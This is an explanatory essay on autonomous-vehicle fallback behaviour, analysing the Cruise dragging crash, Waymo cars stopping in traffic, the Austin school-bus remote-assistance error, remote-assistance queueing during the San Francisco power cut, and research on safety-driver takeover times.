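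| Continue slowly | Most of the ADS | The fault won't get worse, and traffic can cope with a slow car |

Even when a car stops in a straight line, its safety depends on the traffic behind. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) loses its sensors and brakes at 6 m/s². A driver following one second behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. Both cars need the same braking distance, but the second car covers 20 metres before braking and the gap was 13 metres, so they collide. If the first car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind can stop in time, but the first car travels 45 metres without sensors instead of 15.

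Brettin and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, had earlier simulated this problem for a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road. They reported that a rear-end collision was likely in a common scenario even when the car braked no harder than a person would.

Choosing between staying in the lane and pulling over means comparing a brief risk with a lasting one. Let a be the chance per minute that something hits the car in the lane, b the same chance at the kerb, t the number of minutes the car will be there, and m the chance that the move itself causes a crash. If all these crashes are equally serious, pulling over is better when

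m < (a − b) × t

Suppose the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000 per minute if the car stays stopped in its lane and 1 in 100,000 per minute once it has pulled over, and the car will wait 20 minutes for a recovery crew. Pulling over is then worthwhile as long as the move itself carries less than about a 1 in 560 chance of a crash. These figures are invented, but they show why designers favour pulling over, because a few seconds of careful driving usually carry much less risk than that. The calculation fails if the car has badly misjudged the risk of the move.

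### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

That happened in San Francisco to a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise and General Motors had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the firm attached a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis to its own report. Cruise filed both documents with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that the redactions are heavy and that Exponent is known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University combined the timelines from both documents and judged the car more harshly (Koopman, 2024).

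At 9:29 p.m., the empty Cruise car was at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, in the lane nearest the kerb, with a Nissan beside it. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards the crosswalk on the far side. A woman stepped into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal and crossed the Cruise car's lane first. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be clear before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

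Oncoming traffic made the pedestrian stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan's driver hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and later fled. The Cruise software had been tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and the paths it predicted were consistent with a collision between them. But it only checked whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's. It apparently had no way to predict that one road user would throw another into the Cruise car's lane.

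The Nissan threw the pedestrian into the path of the Cruise car. She landed about 6.5 metres in front of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software had lost its steady track of her during the first collision and recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently. It still detected an unknown object in the road ahead and treated it as a possible person. It sent the command to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact, when she was about 2 metres away. Stopping from 19 mph in that distance requires a deceleration of more than 1.5 g, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. The car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her.

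The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Her body resisted the movement, and the car's wheel speeds stopped matching. The software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact, with a rear tyre on her legs. Otherwise the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

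Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had requested the brakes no later than the moment she landed in its lane. This is a demanding test, because no real system reacts instantly. But Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. At that point the Cruise car was doing 17.6 mph and was about 23 metres from where it would hit her. With a half-second reaction and firm braking, it needed about 8 metres to stop.

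Exponent compared the car with a human driver, who might take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and would probably have hit her too. The comparison is fair to Cruise for the first impact, but it doesn't excuse what followed. Exponent also found that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

### Why the car moved again

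Cruise's software could respond to a collision with an emergency stop or with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane at the edge of the road. A side collision triggered the second response. The software classified collisions by the tracked position of the object, which was wrong in this case. Koopman notes that the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar at such close range. The software classified the impact as a side collision, although the front bumper had struck her first.

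The car could still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software decided the car had not reached an acceptable stopping place. In its own summary of the findings, Cruise describes the map error as a contributing factor and not a leading cause. Correcting either error alone would probably have kept the car still.

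After a collision, the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as it would a pedestrian, so its unstable classification of her made no difference at this stage. It needed an accurate location for her but had the wrong one.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, such as another car scraping a robotaxi's door. Both cars can usually still drive, nobody is on the ground, and stopping in a traffic lane risks a second crash. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may also have been responding to months of public criticism of its cars for blocking lanes. This is speculation, since the only reason given in the redacted analysis is the wish to reach a minimal-risk condition.

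Moving is far riskier when a person is under the car. Using the invented figures above, waiting one minute in the lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash. Driving forward over somebody is almost certain to injure them badly. If the two outcomes are equally serious, waiting is better whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000. The Cruise car had just braked for a possible person, hit something and run over it, so the chance was far higher. A minute would also have given remote staff enough time to look. Cruise's staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then.

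### Which parts fell short

Exponent reported no hardware or software failure as a source of the crash. Koopman takes this as evidence that developers must look for functional insufficiencies as well as faults. In the table, "fell short" means that the part's output was wrong or too poor for the car's needs. It does not indicate whether the part also broke its specification, because Cruise published no specifications.

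| Part | What it did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Side camera | Had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from impact to final stop | Worked |
| Tracking | Lost her after the Nissan hit her; later detected her legs briefly but didn't track them | Fell short |
| Prediction | Ignored a possible collision between two other road users | Apparently followed its design |
| Braking for unknown objects | Braked for a possible person about half a second after she landed in the lane | Followed its design, but late |
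| Collision detection | Reported a side impact | Fell short |
| Post-collision rule | Ordered a move to the outermost lane | Followed its design |
| Map | Mislabelled the lane edge | Fell short |
| Wheel-speed monitoring | Detected a mismatch and stopped the car | Followed its design |

Engineers designed the check in the last row to protect the car's ability to control its own movement. It limited the dragging only by luck, because her body disturbed the wheels.

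Without the specifications, outsiders can't tell whether the crash was a component failure or a mixed case. If the map was supposed to label every lane edge correctly, the single wrong entry violated its specification. Since a correct entry would probably have kept the car still, the dragging would then count as a component failure by the strict test. But robotaxi designers know that maps contain some errors and that collision detection sometimes misjudges an impact. This design had no independent check to prevent two such errors from sending the car forward over a person.

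Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it. Nothing in the published analysis suggests that Cruise had such a requirement. This rule would have protected the woman whichever part was wrong, because losing track of her would have been a reason for the car to stay still.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because their collision-detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The updated software was meant to keep the car stationary after a collision like this one. Cruise did not publish how the new software decides when a car may move, or how often that decision is wrong. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company failed to tell regulators about the dragging, and General Motors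 stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. As a result, the updated software never built up a long record in driverless traffic.

### When the stopped car is the hazard

A stopped car can also endanger people. In March 2026, a Waymo car reportedly stopped in the road in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a nearby mass shooting, in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. First responders had to steer the car out of the way. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) use this case in *When Stopping Fails* to argue that a stop can be unsafe even when there is no collision.

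A collection of 11 reports from 2022 to 2026, drawn from the press, public hearings and official filings, includes cases in which driverless cars stopped and obstructed traffic. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis repeatedly stopped in lanes open to moving traffic and held up buses, light rail and streetcars. That year, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the city's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

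Drivers can usually get past one stationary car. When a storm or a network fault affects a whole fleet, as in the North Beach and Austin weather cases, many cars stop at once, and designers can no longer assume that traffic can flow round them. Designers can miss this problem if they consider one car at a time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stood in the road while overloaded remote staff worked through their requests.

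Tandon and colleagues sort the failures by whether they arose in perception, planning or control. These labels are guesses, because press reports don't show what the software was doing. For instance, it isn't clear from the public account of the blocked ambulance whether the Waymo car was performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre or had stopped for another reason.

Their collection also supports the title less well than it first appears. Seven of the 11 reports describe a stop that got in somebody's way, and one of those concerns a food delivery robot. In most of the others, including the Cruise case, a vehicle moved when it should have stayed still. In their discussion, the researchers attribute the woman's additional injuries to the car's sudden stop, but Exponent's data show that the car caused those injuries by driving on. They acknowledge that their sample is small and that nobody collects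 reports of such incidents centrally. The sample shows that harmful stops happen, but not how often, or whether they outnumber the crashes that stopping prevents.

Their main proposal is to let people at the scene influence the car. The software would recognise gestures and spoken instructions, estimate its confidence in both the instruction and the person's authority, and check that the requested move is safe and lawful before making it. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions. The proposal would help most when a car blocks an ambulance, because the paramedic can see exactly what the car needs to do. When a storm stops a dozen cars, something simpler is needed, such as a map of places where a car can wait without blocking anything.

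### Leaving a minimal-risk condition

After a car stops, somebody has to decide whether it may move again. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards describe how a car reaches a minimal-risk condition in much more detail than how it leaves one. Their study covers private cars, but most of the problems also apply to robotaxis.

European Union rules allow a fully automated car to leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre has gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to be involved before the car resumes driving. In Germany, a remote operator reviews the manoeuvres that the ADS proposes. In Switzerland, if the ADS can't resume driving by itself, only a driver at the scene may move the car. None of these rules covers what to do if the cause remains, or if the car has recovered only partly, for example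 when it can drive but has lost its backup power supply.

These rules might not have helped the woman in San Francisco. They apply after a car has reached a minimal-risk condition, and the Cruise car's software had not classified it as having reached one. The car was still on its way to the outermost lane when it dragged her. A rule against moving after a collision has to cover every stop, including one that the software classifies as a pause in the middle of a manoeuvre.

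To study what happens after a stop, Kröger and Brettin drew scenario trees for five of their reasons, in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. A scenario tree starts from a cause, such as a failure of the car's power supply, and splits at each yes-or-no question until it reaches an outcome. In most cases, the car could safely reach a minimal-risk condition. In some, it would have continued driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design. Many branches ended with the car temporarily back in traffic, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. The trees are useful for finding situations that the rules overlook, but not for ranking them, because the branches have no probabilities.

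The best decision depends on where the car has stopped. In a motorway lane, the case for moving it quickly is strong. But the remote connection could drop halfway, a damaged car could swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to set off. On a hard shoulder, it can be safer to leave a working car where it is, because rejoining fast traffic from a standstill is dangerous. In a city, speeds are lower and drivers are used to stopped vehicles, so the operator usually has more time.

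Sometimes both staying and moving are too dangerous. Kröger and Brettin conclude that this problem must be addressed before the trip, and that a car should perhaps not drive in places where its fallback would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the normal driving there. A robotaxi that drives well on a long bridge with no shoulder might have to avoid the bridge until it has an acceptable way to stop there. Operators would lose some useful routes, but the restriction follows from the difference between minimal and low risk.

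Brettin and colleagues apply the same principle to cars that rely on a remote operator. Suppose an ADS reaches a construction site it can't handle and an operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car has to fall back on an ADS that wasn't designed for construction sites. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing such help only where the car can still reach an adequate minimal-risk condition without any connection, using a separate onboard system built for that purpose. ISO 23793-1, by contrast, assigns the manoeuvre to the ADS itself.

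In the paper's example, the ADS can handle a highway in dry weather, and the remote operator can take over in rain because the separate system can stop the car safely in rain. Nothing on board can stop it safely in snow, so the authorities might permit the service in summer but not in winter. The paper presents a concept and no working system. It concedes that a system able to stop the car safely without human help would itself count as Level 4. Building one could therefore be almost as hard as the problem it is meant to solve, although stopping is a smaller task than completing a trip.

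### Is stopping the safe default?

The best argument for stopping is that it relies least on a system that has just proved unreliable. A car needs working brakes to stop, but it also needs perception, prediction, a map and steering to drive somewhere else. A stationary car can't run anybody over, and a crash at low speed is much less severe because a car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed. Engineers can also test a stop far more thoroughly than an open-ended search for somewhere better to wait.

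The Cruise crash supports this argument. The car stopped, and if it had stayed there, the woman would not have been dragged. The fault was in a rule that treated the first stop as inadequate.

However, this argument covers only harm caused by the car's movement. A stopped car can also be hit by a driver behind who can't brake in time or by a truck approaching in a motorway lane, and it can delay an ambulance on its way to a patient. On most city streets these risks are small in the first few seconds but grow the longer the car stays stopped. On a motorway they can be serious from the start.

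Stopping is therefore a sound default for a car that can no longer interpret the scene on a slow street, but it is a poor plan for the next half-hour. The San Francisco car should have stayed still and the Austin car should have got out of the way, because the right response depends on whether the car has evidence that it may have hit someone. After contact with anything that might be a person, a car should stay where it is until somebody has looked underneath, even if it blocks the road. A car that has touched nothing and can detect clear space around it has much less reason to stay put when a paramedic needs it to move a few metres.

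## Remote assistance

When a robotaxi's software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote worker, who may be in another state or on another continent. The worker's answer can determine whether the car moves, so the worker's role needs a specification, as every other part of the system does.

Most of what outsiders know about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, who wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and the driverless-trucking company Aurora (2026) all replied. Their letters are the companies' own accounts and cover procedures much more fully than results.

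### Advice, driving and monitoring

Remote assistance, unlike remote driving, leaves the ADS in control of the car. The J3016 definition, as Brettin and colleagues quote it, also describes it as "event-driven", meaning a person helps only when the ADS meets a situation it can't manage. A monitor, by contrast, watches the car continuously and has to notice trouble unprompted, as Uber's safety driver was supposed to do in Tempe.

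Waymo says its agents don't monitor cars but wait in a pool, answer a request from one car and then return to the pool. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but help a particular car only when its ADS requests it. In both cases, remote assistance depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty, so a car that mistakes a closed freeway lane for an open one has nothing to trigger a request.

The line between assistance and driving is less clear than the definitions suggest. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can, as a last resort, take direct control of a stopped robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road by making it creep forward at 2 mph at a fixed steering angle. This looks very close to remote driving, though as of February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only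 in training.

### One request from start to finish

A Waymo car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", according to Waymo's letter. The system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of task. In the simplest tasks, the agent checks whether the car is empty or clean. In harder ones, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. A senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing.

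Companies give their remote agents different information. Zoox shows its staff what the ADS detects, including sounds, and its planned next move. Motional's staff have access to the outside cameras and sensors but can't see the cabin. Waymo's letter doesn't describe the screen an agent uses to answer a factual question.

A car's request for help can take several forms. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". In other cases, the agent only answers yes or no.

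The ADS stays in control while it waits for a remote agent's answer. Waymo says the average time between request and answer is "a matter of seconds", and that in the vast majority of cases the ADS resolves the question before the agent replies.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that received a suggested path, detected a cyclist about to enter it, and waited for the cyclist to pass. This is a safeguard for suggested paths because the ADS can compare them with what its sensors detect.

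A factual answer is harder to check. If the ADS requests help because it can't detect whether a bus has its signals on, it has little information to check the reply against. A collision test won't catch a false reply if the lane beside the bus is clear. It is legal to pass a bus that isn't showing its signals, so a false reply could lead the ADS to break the law even if it rejects every path that leads to a collision.

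Remote staff also help after a crash. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it stopped in its lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Waymo told Markey that the ADS is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without an agent's confirmation. Waymo did not explain in its letter how the car first makes sure that nobody is underneath it, a question raised by the Cruise crash in San Francisco.

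### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes each way and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

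The NTSB pieced together what happened next, partly from video:

1. An empty Waymo car, travelling east in the lane nearest the centre, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed in the right-hand eastbound lane.
5. An agent in Novi answered "No".
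6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus illegally had human drivers, but that doesn't explain the agent's answer.

In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) wrote that the other cars prompted the ADS's question. That is plausible, since traffic flowing past a bus is some evidence that its signals are off. But the NTSB gives only the order of events, not why the ADS asked. If the passing cars did prompt the question, the ADS had stopped correctly, and other drivers' violations then made it less certain that it needed to stop.

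The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Investigators have since added another case, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The software conflict behind Waymo's 2025 recall may not have contributed to the 12 January incident, because the car requested remote assistance and received a wrong answer. Waymo says it has not been cited for passing a school bus since March 2026, according to The Straits Times.

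### How one word can remove a car's caution

Whether the ADS should have driven on depends on how it combined the agent's answer with its own evidence. Suppose, in a constructed example, that the ADS puts the chance that the signals are on at 90 per cent, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are on after the agent answers "No" is

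0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

If passing a bus that is loading children is 50 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading children is below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. At 16 per cent it should wait, even though the agent is right 98 times out of 100. If the software instead discards its own estimate and treats the agent's answer as a fact, it sets the chance to zero and the car goes.

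A "No" from a second agent would lower the probability to about 0.4 per cent, and the car could reasonably proceed. One "No" would also be enough if the ADS had started with a lower probability, such as 30 per cent. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs an agent's answer, or what probability the software had assigned in Austin.

The second agent helps only if the two make their mistakes independently. If the first agent in Austin pressed the wrong key or looked too quickly, a second would probably have caught the mistake. If the picture didn't show the lights, both agents would have made the same mistake. A flashing light is dark part of the time, so a still image can miss it. A few seconds of video would be a better remedy than a second agent.

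The wording of the question also matters. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and an agent who thought the vehicle was some other kind of bus would answer "No" without considering the signals. A hasty "No" also lets the car proceed, whereas it would keep the car stopped if the question were "Has the school bus switched off its lights and folded its stop arms?" The agent needs an "I can't tell" option that keeps the car stopped too. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't specify whether the agent in Novi had one.

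Finally, the ADS could check the scene again just before it moves. The stop arms were out the whole time, so if the software had recognised them in any later frame, that would have contradicted the answer, and the ADS could have sent the question to a supervisor instead of driving on.

None of this would require many people. If Waymo's cars sent 5,000 requests a week about school buses and a second agent spent 30 seconds on each, the extra work would total about 42 hours a week. School buses run for perhaps four hours a day, five days a week, so Waymo would need about two more agents during those hours.

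### When every car asks at once

Remote assistance is cheap because only a few cars usually need it at the same moment. If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 asks for help once an hour, and an agent spends 30 seconds on each request, the requests add up to about 8.3 hours of work every hour, which keeps an average of 8.3 agents busy.

The company needs more than nine agents because requests arrive unevenly. Telephone engineers developed the standard formula for calculating how many more a century ago, when they had to decide how many lines an exchange needed. By this formula, which assumes that requests are independent of each other, nearly half of requests have to wait if there are ten agents, but only about one in 2,300 if there are 20. Those 20 agents would be idle more than half the time, so a manager could think the service was overstaffed.

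If something happens across the city that makes each car request help every five minutes, answering all the requests would take 100 agents. The 20 on duty can answer 2,400 requests an hour, but 12,000 are coming in, so the backlog initially grows by 9,600 an hour.

The queue can't keep growing like that, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask again. The fleet settles into a pattern where each car drives for five minutes and then waits for 20, so about 800 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment. The queue gets close to that size within 15 minutes. Even after the cars go back to asking once an hour, the agents need nearly half an hour to clear it.

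Every part of this service works as specified, since the cars ask for help when they are unsure and the agents answer correctly in 30 seconds. But it was wrong to assume that requests are independent. The calculation also assumes that a car can't continue without an answer, which makes it pessimistic for a fleet like Waymo's. If the cars resolved more than 80 per cent of the requests themselves, 20 agents could keep up.

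### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut that at one point affected 130,000 customers put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes social media videos of Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may still ask for a "confirmation check" before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. Waymo acknowledged that the delays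 added to congestion on already jammed streets. It paused the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

This fits the queueing example well, but the total workload seems too small to explain a backlog. If the cars had asked for confirmation at all 7,000 junctions and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the total would have been about 58 hours of work. Seventy agents, the number Waymo gave Markey two months later, could do that in 50 minutes. Either the requests arrived very close together, or each took far longer than 30 seconds. Longer answers seem likely to have contributed, because a junction full of stuck traffic is harder to judge than one with a dark signal and no queue. Few of the agents on duty may also have held the right certificate. The 7,000 figure counts only junctions the cars got across, so it leaves out any where they stayed stuck.

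Lost connections may have contributed too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. A car that can't reach an agent has to wait, like one at the back of the queue, but hiring more agents doesn't help it. Waymo's account doesn't mention the networks or state how many cars stopped. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* states that hundreds of cars stopped and that they blocked emergency vehicles, but it gives no source for either claim.

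Some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. If an agent correctly tells the third car in a line that it may go, it still can't move until the first car does. Helping the cars that block the most traffic first would clear the streets sooner than helping cars in the order their requests arrived.

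Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars when there is a regional power cut, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively" and ask remote agents for confirmation less often. This directly addresses the spike in requests, but Waymo added the confirmation checks for safety, and each one it removes leaves a decision to the software alone. If agents almost always confirmed what the car was about to do, removing the checks makes little difference to safety. Waymo must know how often agents disagreed, but it hasn't published the figure.

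Zoox instead tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road keeps the load within what the staff can handle if the company reacts before a queue forms. In the constructed fleet, it would have a few minutes to react.

### What the companies told the Senate inquiry

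Markey's office published its findings at the end of March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey, a Democrat, led the investigation as an individual senator rather than through a committee. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican in the House of Representatives, had also objected to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines.

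The table combines the companies' letters with answers that Markey's staff obtained afterwards. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the agent, and does not include the time the agent needs to think.

| Company | Where the agents work | Can they move the vehicle directly? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
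| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms; at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Only with the 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 ms |

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the number of requests per mile had fallen substantially. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. These percentages do not indicate whether the total number of interactions has changed.

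Waymo's staffing limits how many requests its remote agents can answer. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the company has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 1.4 million a week. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so agents can answer at most about one request every three miles. The true rate is probably far lower, since requests would wait in long queues if agents were always busy. This limit shows that nobody is driving these cars remotely, but a regulator would need the actual rate to judge how the service would cope with another power cut.

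Markey's office also criticised Waymo for relying on overseas agents, who make up about half its total and need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that these agents learn local road rules, pass tests for each type of request and leave the most complex tasks to the American team. The criticism has some merit, because rules about school buses differ between countries and an agent who has never had to stop for one may not know what to look for. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so moving all the work to the United States wouldn't prevent every such mistake, even if location matters.

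Training and working hours vary widely between companies. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Waymo retrains its agents every six months and withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed the industry's voluntary guidance. The audit is better evidence than a company's own claims, but it checked training and procedures, and Waymo doesn't report that the audit measured how often agents are wrong. None of the companies gave Markey an error rate.

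The sharpest criticism from Markey's office is that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' promise that their cars ignore dangerous advice. This criticism is right at least about answers to factual questions, because the companies' examples all concern paths that the car can check for obstacles. None describes a car rejecting a false statement about a traffic signal.

### Delay and understanding

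Markey's office treats network delay as a major risk and cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car covers four metres in that time. The office acknowledges that no research has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance, where the ADS steers and brakes and the car is often stopped.

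For a stationary car, the time an agent takes to reply matters much more than network delay. A pedestrian walks about 35 centimetres during Waymo's 250-millisecond delay from the Philippines, and 14 metres while an agent takes ten seconds to reply. Waymo is therefore probably right that the extra tenth of a second from overseas makes little difference. Network delay matters most for Tesla, because its operators can drive the car, but Tesla did not say how long its delay is. It did say that its system checks the connection quality before accepting an operator's commands.

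Markey's office asked whether the agent in Austin made the mistake because of an outdated picture. A normal delay can't explain it, since the bus was standing still with its stop arms out. The picture would have to have been many seconds old, or taken before the bus's signals came on.

A more likely problem is that the agent had too little time or context to understand the scene. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, what it means and what will probably happen next. Drivers build it up as they approach a junction, but a remote agent joins partway through and has to form a judgement from a screen within seconds. In Austin, a glance at the street would have shown traffic moving past the bus, which could easily suggest that the signals were off.

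Waymo scores its agents on accuracy and response time. Measuring time is reasonable because a slow answer leaves a car blocking the road, but an agent who spends ten more seconds looking for a stop arm gets a worse time. The pressure to hurry is greatest during a backlog, which is also when the scenes are hardest to read.

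## Human authority in the car and on the road

A person has effective authority over a driverless car only if four conditions hold at once:

- the person may overrule the car;
- the person knows that the car needs overruling;
- enough time remains to act;
- the person has a means of acting that the car obeys.

A remote agent who has permission to redirect a car but can't see the flashing lights on a bus does not meet the second condition. The table shows how all four conditions apply to people in and around the car.

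| Person | May overrule the car | Knows it is needed | Has time | Has a means the car obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Yes, that is the job | Only while watching the road | Often just seconds | Steering wheel and pedals |
| Passenger | May end the ride but not drive | Usually, if awake | Varies | A request to pull over, or a call to the company |
| Police officer | Yes, by law | Usually | Seconds on a freeway, longer at a stationary scene | Gestures, if the car recognises them; a phone call; a patrol car |
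| Firefighter | Yes, at an emergency scene | Often only once the car is in the way | Little, with a fire to fight | Gestures or a phone call |

### The person in the driver's seat

A safety driver is best able to intervene, because turning the wheel or pressing the brake immediately takes control from the ADS. However, it is hard for the driver to notice the problem early enough.

Most takeover experiments put people in a driving simulator, let the automation drive, sound an alert and time the response. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds. People holding a phone or tablet took longer, and people in urgent situations responded faster. Response times vary widely when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton,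 2017), 26 drivers asked to resume control at their own pace at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

Uber's car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for an average driver to respond and stop. At 45 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. A driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds to respond therefore needs the alert a little over four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. At 65 mph, the driver needs it 4.8 seconds before, or about 140 metres away. Many drivers are slower than average, so a sensible design would allow much more time. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a Level 3 car to give its driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts to stop by itself, unless there is a severe failure.

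A driver with both hands on the wheel can still drive badly. In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control.

In one respect, these experiments are easier than a safety driver's job, because an alert tells people when to act. When an ADS misinterprets a scene, it usually detects no problem and so gives no alert. The driver then has to spot the mistake unprompted, perhaps in the fourth hour of a shift, and people are bad at this. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. Bored people also look away, and then have to regain situation awareness before choosing a response.

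A safety driver's job of watching for errors gets harder as the software improves. Suppose an ADS makes one dangerous error every 50,000 miles and a safety driver covers 100 miles a shift. The driver will meet one about every 500 shifts, or roughly every two years, and will learn from the rest that watching is unnecessary. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that after cameras showed employees napping and putting on make-up at speed, the company had abandoned a highway feature that relied on human takeovers.

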